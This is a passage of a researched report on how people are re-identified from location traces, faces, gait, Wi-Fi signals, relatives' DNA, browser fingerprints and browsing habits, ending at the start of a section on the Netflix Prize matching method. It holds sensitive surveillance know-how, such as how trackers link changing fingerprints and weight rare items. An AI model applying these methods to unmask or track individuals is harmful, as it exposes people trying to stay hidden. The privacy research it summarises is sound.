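Krumm also tested how much the data had to be altered to hide drivers' homes. He counted addresses instead of names so that the poor directory would not affect the results. With unaltered data, his best method found 22 of the 172 addresses. To prevent it from finding any, he had to delete every point within about two kilometres of the home or round every position to a grid with five-kilometre spacing. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five kilometres still left one address exposed. A traffic survey could work without data from the streets around drivers' homes, but errors of five kilometres would make most location services useless.

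Mishra and colleagues found the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy in Nagoya. They first shifted each point at random, using a method with a formal privacy guarantee and a radius of one kilometre. The shifted data still matched the city's crowd patterns, but repeated visits to the same address leaked information about it, much as averaging a hundred nights of noisy locations does. A second method sometimes replaced the true cell with a random one. It badly distorted the population map when the settings were strong enough to hide where people lived and worked, and most of the protection disappeared at settings that preserved the map.

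That verdict applies to data that somebody wants to publish and use. A person who only wants to hide doesn't need the population map to stay accurate, so heavy noise would suit her well. But she can add it only to what her own phone sends to apps. The carrier knows which antenna her phone is using, and only the carrier can make that record less precise.

A publisher can also release only totals, such as the number of phones in each cell in each hour. Unicity can't be measured without individual records, but totals can still leak information about individuals. Mishra and colleagues cite two attacks from 2017. One reconstructed individual movements from aggregated data, and the other tested whether a particular person's data was included in the totals.

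None of these studies tested switching the phone off. A phone that is off adds no points to the record, which protects what its owner does during that time but does much less to protect the rest of the record. If four points are enough to identify the owner, switching the phone off for an afternoon still leaves hundreds. The network that Pyrgelis and colleagues studied logged an average of 279 events per user in a day.

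### Gaps and companions

That network also logged when a phone switched off or on and which base station it was using. If a phone had no activity for two hours, the network contacted it to check that it was still connected. A phone that had left the network was therefore easy to tell from an idle one, and the log showed when and where it left and returned. Schneier's imagined search for pairs of phones that switch off together relies on this kind of record.

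Gaps in a location record can also reveal where someone lives. Krumm's receivers stopped recording when the car stopped, so one of his methods weighted each point by the time until the next one. A point at 8 p.m. followed by nothing until 8 a.m. counted heavily. He identified as many drivers by name with this method as with any other. Deleting the points near a home also leaves a gap. If the deleted area is a circle centred on the house, an attacker can work out the circle from where the tracks break off and find the house at its centre. Krumm therefore moved the centre of each circle by a random distance. In the Japanese data, the quietest day in the residential areas was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck, which helped to confirm the calendar.

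Other people's phones are harder to control. If Nora leaves her phone at home and spends the weekend at a cottage with her sister, whose phone is on, an observer who knows they travelled together can infer Nora's location from her sister's record. Companions can also help put names to anonymous records. Pyrgelis and colleagues describe an earlier attack that matched encounters between phones to friendships on a social network, since people who often meet are often friends. Its three datasets had fewer than 100 users each, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work across a city. The attack also requires everybody to carry a phone, and none of the studies here measured how often a companion's phone reveals the location of someone without one.

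### Who is missing

These datasets track phones and cars, which some people use more than others. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of Shenzhen's population, and adding more points never raised the figure above about 80 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the city's mobile users called frequently, compared with 80 per cent in the United States. Some of the rest may have had more than one number, which would split their movements between records. Records made only when someone calls or texts reveal little about people who seldom do either. Those people are more exposed in records of every contact with the network, like those Pyrgelis and colleagues used.

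The volunteers and customers in these studies were also going about their ordinary lives. Somebody in hiding would probably break the routines that revealed homes and workplaces, and might borrow or replace a phone, so unicity measured on commuters may overstate the risk to such a person. People who carry no phone do not appear in the carriers' records. A unicity of 95 per cent therefore applies only to phone users and does not measure how easily someone could trace people without phones through a camera, a bank card or a relative.

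## Laboratory tests of faces, gait, Wi-Fi signals and DNA

Leaving a phone at home doesn't hide a person's face or gait, or stop them from leaving DNA on the things they touch. Researchers have tested how well people can be identified from these traits and from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. The tests range in size from one with 70 volunteers on a fixed path to one with a gallery of 12 million photographs.

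### How a face becomes a list of numbers

Face-recognition software first finds the face in a picture and aligns it so that the eyes fall in the same place each time. A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. The software compares this embedding with those of known people and gives each person a similarity score.

Developers train the network on many pictures of many people until it produces similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. None of the numbers measures a simple feature such as the width of the nose. The trained network also works on faces that were not in its training data, so adding someone to a gallery can take a single photograph.

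Suppose that an embedding has only three numbers, and that the software scales every list to a length of 1. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is then

*s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃

and the distance between them is √(2 − 2*s*), so a high similarity means a short distance. Here is a picture from a station camera, compared with two passport photographs.

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to station picture | Distance |
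|---|---|---|---|
| Station camera | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | | |
| Nora's passport | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Ida's passport | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 1.02 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software would name Nora. If her photograph weren't in the gallery, Ida's would score highest, but still below the threshold, so the software would name nobody.

Face recognition algorithms score similarity on different scales, so a lower score from one can be stronger evidence of a match than a higher score from another. *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests (Grother, 2026), compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm by NEC gave them a score of 0.562, which was too weak to count as a match because pictures of two different people score that high about once in 500 comparisons. A 2025 algorithm by Paravision gave them only 0.4118, but this was a strong match because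 different people score that high on its scale less than once in two million comparisons. At that rate, a search through 12 million strangers would still produce about six false matches, so a very large gallery needs a stricter threshold.

### Searching 12 million photographs

The best face recognition software rarely misses a person or raises a false alarm when the pictures are good. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an NEC algorithm missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found in NIST's one-to-many test, at a threshold that gave a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for someone not in the database. But NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes error rates this low to mugshots, for which the subject cooperates and an attendant checks the picture, and warns that accuracy is lower elsewhere.

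Grother tested harder pictures by using other photographs of himself to search for his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. In about 2023, 15 algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he searched with pictures in sunglasses, in shadow or with his head turned 60 degrees. By 2026, searches also succeeded with a full profile and a picture with his head tilted 55 degrees. Three pictures still gave poor results. One search did not return his portrait among the first 50 candidates, another succeeded with only one algorithm, which ranked it fifteenth, and the third ranked it first but with a weak score.

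One man's photo album isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much the range of usable pictures has widened. Grother now says that face search will succeed every time if the operator has a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the photograph on file isn't too old, and the image wasn't manipulated or taken under very bad conditions. Most of these requirements depend on the operator, and someone who wants to hide can influence only a few.

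Ageing mainly helps people avoid recognition if their photograph on file was taken when they were young. In tests with 3.8 million searches and a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, an early-2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males whose photographs on file dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. With another algorithm, misses rose only slowly as the gap between photograph and search grew from 10 to 15 years, so an adult can't expect to avoid recognition by waiting a few years.

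Poor images protect people from face recognition less than they seem to. Turning the head away from the camera makes the software miss more genuine matches but also produce more false ones. Very small faces can have a similar effect. In one of Grother's examples, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a photograph of somebody else. A blurred frame may hide the person in it but lead the police to someone else.

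False matches are also much more common in some groups than in others. Grother gives results for one algorithm with a threshold set to wrongly match about one pair of strangers in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched one pair in 24,000 from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 from West Africa. In his example from the one-to-many tests, the threshold was set for one false alarm in 500 searches. The actual rate was one in 16 for East Asian women, about 80 times the rate of about one in 1,300 for East European men. Identical twins, about 0.7 per cent of Americans, are hard to tell apart at any threshold.

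### Faces in video and at a distance

People who walk past a camera rarely pose for it, but a video gives face recognition software many frames to choose from. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

| Setting | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
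| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 in 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| News footage | 935 | 100 in 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the galleries and the permitted false alarms differ, but the change within each row is large. In the concourse, a person on the list had about a one in three chance of getting past the best software in 2015 and a one in 20 chance in 2024. The 2024 figure is approximate because the footage covered only 50 people. News footage remained difficult because celebrities often appear side-on and their gallery photographs were also uneven.

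Distance affects face recognition mostly by reducing the number of pixels on the face. Hom and colleagues tested cooperating subjects and found that a long lens made recognition possible at 300 metres, even through heavily shimmering air, with a gallery of 48,000 and false alarms in 1 per cent of searches. Accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the lens from that of distance. They filmed 70 people outdoors from up to 100 metres away and compared the pictures with selfie videos the volunteers had recorded on phones. A camera with an optical zoom on the third floor of a building captured faces averaging 210 by 250 pixels, and four face-recognition models missed 0.4 to 2.5 per cent of genuine matches. The volunteers had stopped and turned towards the camera for these pictures.

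Without the zoom, the average face at 100 metres was 18 by 22 pixels, with four pixels between the eyes. From the third floor, the models did little better than chance. When set so that both error rates were equal, they rejected 37 to 44 per cent of genuine pairs and accepted the same share of false ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. From the ground floor, the best models recognised about 80 per cent of genuine pairs when they combined 40 video frames with ten enrolment pictures. A person in a distant crowd is therefore fairly safe from an ordinary wide-angle camera, but can't tell from the street which lens a camera has.

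### Recognising a walk

Gait recognition is meant for footage in which the face is too small or turned away. The software cuts the walker out of each frame as a black-and-white silhouette. A neural network converts the sequence of silhouettes into a list of numbers that reflects body shape and movement, which is then compared with lists from earlier walks. Face recognition works on the same principle, but a gait search needs an earlier video of the person walking, and official files contain far fewer such videos than portraits.

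The best recent scores come from an annual competition. *Human Identification at a Distance* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 round, HID 2025, in which 23 teams submitted final results. The organisers supplied one labelled sequence for each of 859 people and one unlabelled sequence to identify, often with different clothes, a bag or another camera angle. The winning team, from Fujitsu, identified 94.2 per cent correctly, and the ninth-placed team 77.6 per cent.

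Some of that success came from the rules. The test was closed-set, and the organisers let the teams fine-tune their models on the gallery, which the two best teams did. The fourth-placed team used a matching method that limits how many sequences can receive the same name, which helps when each person appears exactly once. On a street, some passers-by may not be in the gallery, and others may appear more than once.

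In Komaty and colleagues' outdoor test, gait models did far worse. The gallery held one ordinary walk for each of the 70 people, and the searches used footage from several weeks later, always from a different direction. The best average result was 28.7 per cent correct, about 20 times the rate from random guessing but too low to pick somebody out of a crowd. The same model scored 26.6 per cent when people pretended to make a phone call, 25 per cent when they carried a bag and 23.8 per cent, about five points below its best result, when they wore a different jacket. The low score with an ordinary walk suggests that most of the difficulty came from distance, camera angle and elapsed time.

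The difference between laboratory and street accuracy is probably smaller than the gap between 94 and 29 per cent suggests, because the competition teams tuned and combined several models while Komaty and colleagues used published models unchanged. A pursuer with time and data could do the same tuning. But Ma and colleagues warn that models trained on standard laboratory datasets often lose much of their accuracy on uncontrolled footage.

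Obstacles such as parked cars and other pedestrians further reduce the accuracy of gait recognition. In *Mind the Gap*, Gupta, Huang and Chellappa (2025) artificially covered up to 60 per cent of each silhouette and built a network to compensate for the missing parts. Their best versions ranked the right person first in 42 per cent of searches on indoor footage and 43 per cent on public outdoor footage. The figure was 30 per cent on BRIAR, a dataset of over 1,000 people filmed from as far as 1,000 metres.

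Gait may be more useful when combined with other traits. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes FarSight, a system that uses face, gait and body shape together, so it can still measure the other two if someone hides her face. With false alarms in 1 per cent of searches for people not in its database, it had 34.3 per cent fewer misses than the same team's earlier system.

### A body in a Wi-Fi signal

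Wi-Fi signals reach a receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls, furniture and people. A person walking through the room absorbs some of the signal and reflects some, so the pattern at the receiver changes with every step. Devices already measure this pattern to correct transmission errors. Because the pattern depends on how the body moves, a recording of it contains information about the walker's gait.

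Until recently, identifying people in this way required modified software on particular network cards. Newer networks produce data that can be used instead. To aim its signal at a laptop, for example, an access point sends a test transmission, and the laptop measures how it arrives and sends back a compressed report. This report, called beamforming feedback, is unencrypted, so anyone within radio range can record it with ordinary equipment. The person being identified doesn't need to carry a device, because the laptop and access point can belong to other people.

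In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) used Wi-Fi signals to record 197 people walking in several styles and from several perspectives. A neural network trained on the recordings identified the walkers with 99.5 per cent accuracy. For large groups, Wi-Fi feedback reports worked better than the more detailed raw measurements, and Todt and colleagues suggest this may be because compression filters out noise.

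Todt and colleagues list 24 earlier systems, of which 15 were tested on no more than 15 people and only one on more than 50. That one reached 80 per cent accuracy with a group of 100. *BFId* is therefore a large step for the field, but 197 people is still a small group. Singling out one of them takes 7.6 bits of information, compared with about 20 for one person in a city of a million.

The result also depends on the network having learned from labelled recordings of the same people at the same site, and every test recording was of one of those people. An employer could collect labelled recordings when staff use their badges at a door. Identifying a stranger who enters a café for the first time would be harder, because nobody has a labelled recording of her walk and the café's walls and tables will affect the signal differently. The 99.5 per cent figure is a reason to worry about tracking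 in buildings people visit every day, but not yet about tracking across cities.

### Relatives' DNA

Face, gait and Wi-Fi searches need an earlier record of the target, but a DNA search can succeed with only a third cousin's record. Relatives inherit identical stretches of DNA from their common ancestors, and the total length of these stretches indicates how close the relationship is. First cousins share about 12.5 per cent of their DNA on average and third cousins about 0.8 per cent. Genealogy websites use these shared stretches to help customers find relatives. When police search such a site with DNA from a crime scene and find a distant cousin of the person who left it, genealogists can use family trees to look for a common ancestor and then for descendants who fit the case.

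In 2018 Californian investigators used the website GEDmatch in this way to identify Joseph DeAngelo, who had evaded them since a series of rapes and murders in the 1970s and 1980s. The same year, in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues used the profiles of 1.28 million customers of MyHeritage, a DNA-testing company, to measure how many other people the method could help trace. About 60 per cent of searches for a person of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. They estimated that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would contain such a relative for nearly everybody in that population.

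A database covering 2 per cent of the population is enough because people have many distant relatives. If someone has *k* relatives of the right kind and each has a chance *p* of being in the database, the chance that at least one is in it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 200 relatives, that chance is 63 per cent when the database covers 0.5 per cent of the population, and 98 per cent when it covers 2 per cent. This simple calculation assumes that relatives decide independently whether to take a test.

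A DNA match to a third cousin only begins the search. Erlich and colleagues estimated that a typical match leads to about 850 candidates. Investigators can reduce these to 16 or 17 if they know the target's sex, her age to within five years and where she lives to within 100 miles. They must then find her among those who remain, which takes time and may fail where family records are poor or a hidden adoption makes the family tree wrong. People from groups that seldom take DNA tests are also harder to identify this way.

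The size of DNA databases is no longer the main obstacle to identifying people through their relatives in the United States. Ancestry, the largest testing company, had over 25 million people in its DNA network by 2024. But Ancestry says it doesn't voluntarily cooperate with police, and since 2019 GEDmatch has limited most police searches to users who agree to them. People who decline every test therefore still depend for much of their protection on company rules, court orders and the choices of others, including cousins they can't stop from taking a test.

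### How the four compare

| | Face | Gait | Wi-Fi | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Close up to about 300 m with a long lens | 100 m and more, with low accuracy | Within reach of a wireless network | None; needs a physical sample |
| Record needed in advance | One photograph | Video of the person walking | Labelled recordings of the person's walk | A relative's profile |
| People in gallery | 12 million | 859 in HID 2025 | 197 | 1.28 million |
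| Can the person change it? | Hardly, but she can cover it | Partly, through clothes, loads and manner of walking | Unclear; *BFId* worked across walking styles | No |

Face recognition is the most serious problem for someone who wants to pass unnoticed, because the gallery of reference images often already exists. Passport offices, police forces and social-media sites hold portraits of most adults in rich countries, and a camera can take a picture for comparison without the person's knowledge. DNA can identify people who are in no gallery, but only after somebody has collected a sample and decided that the case justifies the work. The Wi-Fi score is higher than any gait score in the table, but it comes from the smallest gallery.

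### From the laboratory to the street

The gait and Wi-Fi scores come from closed-set tests, in which everyone tested is already in the database, so they don't measure the false alarms that an open-set search in a street would raise. NIST's face tests are a better guide to street use because they include searches for people who aren't in the database. But their false-alarm rates apply to particular databases and populations, and because the rates differ between groups, the same threshold can produce quite different results at another station.

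Test data can mislead developers as well. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that the large supply of research data has contributed to a growing mismatch between test results and performance on a system's intended task. Most of the 70 volunteers in *GaitFace*, for example, had light skin, and all followed the same path. Volunteers also have no reason to avoid the camera. Hom and colleagues excluded evasion from their evaluation, so their miss rates don't apply to someone who wears a mask or heavy make-up. Other researchers have tested those disguises separately.

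In some ways, people are easier to identify in real life than in laboratory tests. A test usually measures one search of one clip, while a resident may pass the same camera for years. The police can also show the picture to someone who knows the suspect, and Grother notes that people may be better than software at recognising those they know well. Recognition also improves as people approach the camera. *GaitFace* found that face recognition was unreliable when volunteers started walking towards the camera from 100 metres away, but nearly perfect once they were within a few metres.

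## Measurements of browser and device fingerprints

Websites usually recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a label that the site stores in the browser and reads back on the next visit. Visitors can delete cookies, but they can't delete a browser fingerprint, because a script works it out again on each visit from the device's settings and hardware.

### What a website can read

Every request for a web page carries the visitor's IP address, which identifies her internet connection, and a "user agent", a line of text that gives the browser and operating system. Scripts on the page can request the screen size, time zone, preferred languages, number of processor cores and much else. Websites need some of this information to fit a page to the screen or show meeting times in the visitor's time zone, so a browser can't withhold all of it.

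Scripts detect other traits by running small tests. To find out whether a computer has a certain font, a script draws text in that font and measures it. If the font is missing, the browser substitutes another, and the measurements usually change. To take a canvas fingerprint, a script makes the browser draw a picture of text, emoji and curves and then reads the pixels, which differ slightly between operating systems, fonts and graphics hardware.

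The script then combines the results. A minimal example in *FP-tracer*, by Boussaha, Hock and colleagues, multiplies the screen's height by its width, adds the user agent and turns the result into a short code. The same input always gives the same code. If an advertising company has this script on a news site and in an online shop, it can treat visits with the same code as coming from one browser. The code is a pseudonym, but it can be linked to a name once the visitor places an order.

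Berke, Bacis and colleagues collected browser and device traits from 8,400 Americans for *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024). Screen size carried 5.5 bits of identifying information, the user agent 4.6, the time zone 2.1 and the language list 1.7. These add up to 13.9 bits, more than the 13.0 needed to single out one person in 8,400, but the traits overlap, so together they carry less than 13.9 bits. The choice of traits can therefore matter more than their number. Some websites collect up to 25, and Boussaha and colleagues found that seven well-chosen ones can distinguish browsers about as well.

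### Volunteers and ordinary visitors

In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation invited people to test their browsers on a website called Panopticlick, and most of the fingerprints it collected were unique. A 2016 study using a similar website, AmIUnique, had much the same result. Both websites attracted people who already cared about online privacy.

For *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry instead collected fingerprints from visitors to the weather and political news pages of one of France's 15 most popular websites. They used the same 17 traits as AmIUnique, with updated tests for fonts and canvas. Only a third of the fingerprints were unique.

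| Study | Fingerprints | Unique, all | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick, 2010 | 470,161 | 84% (94% with Flash or Java) | | |
| AmIUnique, 2016 | 118,934 | 89% | 90% | 81% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues, 2018 | 2,067,942 | 34% | 36% | 19% |
| The same, in samples of AmIUnique's size | 118,934 | | 56% | 29% |

The French site's larger sample explains part of the difference, but even in samples of equal size its visitors were much less distinctive. Their equipment was more ordinary, with Linux running on under 1 per cent of their computers, compared with 17 per cent of AmIUnique's. They also lived in one country, so 98 per cent shared a time zone, which therefore carried only 0.16 bits of identifying information, compared with 3.3 in AmIUnique's sample. Browser makers were also removing plugins, which are add-on programs such as Flash. The list of installed plugins had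 been the most revealing trait on computers. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues recalculated their results as if every computer had the same list, the share of computers with a unique fingerprint fell from 36 to 17 per cent.

The study's method may also have made the figure slightly too low. It used a cookie to avoid counting a visitor twice, so someone who deleted the cookie and came back could appear as two people with the same fingerprint, neither of them unique.

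Sharing a fingerprint gave computer users little protection. Only about 8 per cent of computers were in groups of more than 50 with identical fingerprints, compared with 59 per cent of phones, which come in a limited number of models. More than half of the computers were in groups of 2 to 50, and an IP address could split many of those groups. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues took computers from groups of more than 50 and changed one trait, such as the fonts or the language list, to another realistic value, more than 85 per cent became unique.

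A script can also read far more than 17 traits. In *Guess Who?*, Andriamilanto, Allard and Le Guelvouit (2020) collected 216 traits from 1,989,365 ordinary browsers, and 81 per cent of the browsers had a unique combination of them. A tracker that collects enough traits can therefore single out most ordinary people, not just the unusual volunteers measured earlier.

In the American sample, people with lower incomes and older people were at greater risk. Berke and colleagues could also infer sex, age, income and race from the traits, with some success, so a fingerprint can reveal something about a person even when it doesn't identify them.

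### Following a fingerprint that changes

Even a unique fingerprint may change within a week. Updates change the user agent, and plugging in a monitor changes the screen size. Earlier research cited by Berke and colleagues found that fingerprints changed in less than five days for half of browsers and in less than ten days for 80 per cent.

A change in one trait produces an entirely different code, so a tracker has to store the traits separately to follow a browser for months. It then looks for an old fingerprint that could have changed into the new one. For example, the operating system should be the same, and the browser version should be the same or higher. If one old record fits well, the tracker links the two. If none fits, or too many do, it starts a new record.

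*FP-STALKER*, a system from 2018, linked fingerprints from 1,905 browsers and tracked the browsers for 54 days on average, and 26 per cent of them for more than 100 days. A real tracker would have to distinguish among millions of browsers. The figures in *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (Allard, 2020) are more encouraging for trackers. On average, 91 per cent of a fingerprint's traits stayed the same between two observations, even when these were nearly six months apart, and a simple comparison could determine, with an error rate of 0.61 per cent, whether two fingerprints came from the same browser.

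However, that test used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, as Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) point out in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*. In a real search, nearly all pairs are non-matching. Comparing one fingerprint with two million others at that error rate would produce about 12,000 false matches. Fingerprints work better over long periods when the tracker can reduce the number of candidates by other means.

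A fingerprint can also help restore a cookie that the user has deleted. A 2022 measurement detected this on 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular websites, according to *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 255 papers on web tracking.

### How many websites do it

Estimates of the share of websites that collect fingerprints range from about 10 to 70 per cent, largely because researchers define fingerprinting differently. Boussaha and colleagues tracked each trait from when a script read it until it left the browser. Of 80,618 domains, 8 per cent sent out highly identifying combinations of traits, while more moderate collection occurred on 75 per cent.

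Most measurements of browser fingerprinting come from crawlers, programs that visit websites automatically. For *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic paid 30 people to visit 3,000 popular websites between them, and sent a crawler to the same pages to find out what it would miss. The crawler missed fingerprinting on 211 (45 per cent) of the 471 sites where the people encountered it.

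On 135 of the 211 sites, the fingerprinting happened on the home page, which the crawler had loaded successfully. Annamalai and colleagues revisited 11 of these by hand. Five ran software that detects bots, and four began fingerprinting only after the visitor accepted cookies, which the crawler never did. The other two remained unexplained. A crawler that accepted cookies would have missed fewer sites. But a bug in the volunteers' software left some fingerprinting out of the count, so the study understated how much the crawler missed.

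Finding a fingerprinting script doesn't prove that a company uses it to track people. Banks and shops also use fingerprinting to detect fraud and bots, and bot detection is partly why the crawler missed so many sites.

### An experiment with advertising bids

In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024) used a system called FPTrace to try to determine what browser fingerprints are used for. On many websites, advertisers bid for each ad space in an auction that runs inside the visitor's browser, so a researcher can record every bid. If advertisers recognise people by their fingerprints, changing the fingerprint should change the bids.

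FPTrace first visited websites about computers to build a profile with an apparent interest in them. It then visited websites that auction ad space, twice with the browser's true fingerprint and once with a false one, keeping the cookies and IP address the same. The two runs with the true fingerprint gave similar results. With the false one, the median bid fell by about a fifth and the highest bid almost doubled. The number of request chains, in which one company's server redirects the browser to another's, fell from more than 36,000 to 6,345. The number of chains that shared data about the user fell by half.

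Advertising systems evidently respond to fingerprints, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they use fingerprints to identify people. Earlier research suggests that advertisers pay more for users they know, yet average bids rose with the false fingerprint. Trackers need fingerprints most when they have no cookies, but when Liu and colleagues deleted the cookies, changing the fingerprint reduced the request chains by only 2 per cent. Perhaps, when the cookies remained, a fingerprint that didn't match them looked like fraud, and companies stopped passing the browser on to others. Liu and colleagues also looked for deleted cookies that had been restored using a fingerprint and found no conclusive case. They ran all their tests on Linux.

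### Recognising people by the sites they visit

Someone who buys a new laptop gets a new fingerprint but probably still reads the same news and uses the same bank. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany. For 95 per cent of them, nobody else in the group had the same four most-visited sites.

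Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these habits could re-identify people by splitting ten hours of each person's browsing in half and comparing the most-visited sites in the two halves.

| Sites in the list | People recognised |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 15 | 90% |

The recognition rate with 15 sites was still 65 per cent when based on two hours of browsing instead of ten. However, the group was small, and the two halves came from adjacent periods, so these rates don't apply to recognition months later.

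Crichton and colleagues used a much larger dataset, averaging 150,000 daily users over two years, and found that browsing habits change slowly, over months to years. They tested whether a tracker could recognise a user whose cookie or IP address had changed. With 15 to 25 browsing sessions before the change and 10 to 15 after it, their model identified the right person in 71.5 per cent of cases. Users lost 78 to 85 per cent of their anonymity, on average, within the first minute of browsing. They estimate that combining habits with browser fingerprints would reach an F-score of 0.87 among 100,000 users, better than either alone.

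This method requires observing visits to many websites, which some companies can do. Google's advertising scripts are on 20 per cent of the million most popular sites, according to Oliveira and colleagues. People who visited fewer pages, a wider variety of sites and less niche material were harder to recognise. Deleting cookies or disguising the browser doesn't change those habits.

### Looking alike or looking different

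Browsers defend their users from fingerprinting in two main ways. Tor Browser makes its users look alike. It reports the same language and time zone for most users and restricts the window to a few fixed sizes. It also hides the IP address by sending traffic through several relays. Brave makes each user look different from one site to the next. It adds small random changes to the data websites read from canvas and other browser features, so a tracker on two websites should get a different fingerprint from the same browser on each.

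Safari and Firefox both standardise some of the details that websites can read and add noise to others. In private windows, Safari standardises fonts and plugins and adds noise to canvas and audio readings. Firefox 145, released in November 2025, hid details such as the true number of processor cores, at first only in private windows and a strict mode. According to a chart described in datawookie's *What's New in Firefox 145?* (2025), about 64 per cent of users have unique fingerprints without protection, compared with 20 per cent with the new version. In 2026, Firefox 151 made screen, touch and canvas readings uniform by default. Mozilla expects this to cut the share of Mac users with unique fingerprints by more than 20 per cent, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026).

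Uniform values give a tracker nothing to collect, but they can break websites. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* explains that tools such as calendars and conferencing software need the real time zone. Vekaria and colleagues report that most browsers have settled on noise because it causes fewer problems. But noise only masks the true reading, so a tracker that can collect many independent readings may be able to average it out, as with the noisy home locations described earlier.

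Blocking fingerprinting scripts can also break a page, because the same script often does something the page needs. Nikkhah Bahrami, Cutler and Bilogrevic (2025), in *Byte by Byte*, built a prototype that blocks only the fingerprinting functions within a script. Its classifier caught 85 per cent of fingerprinting functions (its recall), and 84 per cent of the functions it flagged were used for fingerprinting (its precision).

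### Rare defences and moving trackers

A defence that few people use is itself a distinguishing trait. Brave used to offer a strict mode that blocked more fingerprinting, but fewer than 0.5 per cent of its users turned it on. A website that could detect the mode would gain at least 7.6 bits of information about a user who had it on. In *Brave browser simplifies its fingerprinting protections*, Edelstein and Sahib gave this as one reason for removing the mode, along with the websites it broke, though they had not seen any website identify users this way.

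Tor Browser has a milder version of the problem. Its users resemble one another, but if only one member of a small forum uses it, the forum's owner can recognise her every time she visits. Customised ad-blocking rules can also make a person recognisable. Using an AI agent to browse doesn't guarantee that a person will blend into a larger group of similar users either. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that several browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus, had distinctive fingerprints.

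Vekaria and colleagues conclude that no browser yet stops fingerprinting without making the web less useful, and that trackers respond to each new defence by moving further from the browser. Safari and Firefox restricted third-party cookies, which belong to outside companies and can follow a user between websites. Trackers then began to store cookies in the name of the website being visited, and nearly 90 per cent of websites now have such cookies. Some trackers also receive data directly from the website's server, a transfer that no browser can block. In 2024, Chrome abandoned its plan to phase out third-party cookies, so trackers can often follow its users without fingerprinting.

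### Identifiers below the browser

Phones and other devices also have identifiers that work outside the browser, such as the advertising ID, a pseudonym that the operating system supplies to apps. If a weather app and a game both share this ID, a data broker can use it to join their records, and governments buy some of the combined data. On Apple's iOS, an app needs the user's permission to get the ID.

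Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices also transmit hardware addresses, which nearby receivers can log. A fixed address would let a chain of shops recognise a phone in every branch, so modern phones replace it with random ones. Vekaria and colleagues cite research that found Wi-Fi randomisation incomplete in practice, and other work showing that devices can be recognised from their Bluetooth transmissions. Small manufacturing differences between radios can distort their signals recognisably, and changing the address or updating the software doesn't remove those differences.

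## Experiments with AI agents that name people from anonymous data

Cookies, fingerprints and advertising IDs tie a person's records together under a pseudonym, but somebody still has to work out who the person is. Until recently this took a skilled investigator hours, so investigators did it only for important targets. Someone whose old forum account contained enough detail to identify them was safe mainly because nobody had the time to look.

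### The Netflix Prize attack

The classical way to avoid that work was to use data that a computer could compare directly. In 2006 Netflix, then a film-rental company, published its customers' film ratings, with the names removed, for a competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

Their method gives each Netflix record a score for how well its films, ratings and dates agree with what the attacker knows about the target. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a popular one. In one later version, a film that *c* people have rated gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so a film with 10 ratings counts nearly four times as much as one with 10,000. The method reports a match only if the highest-scoring record is ahead of the second by a clear margin.

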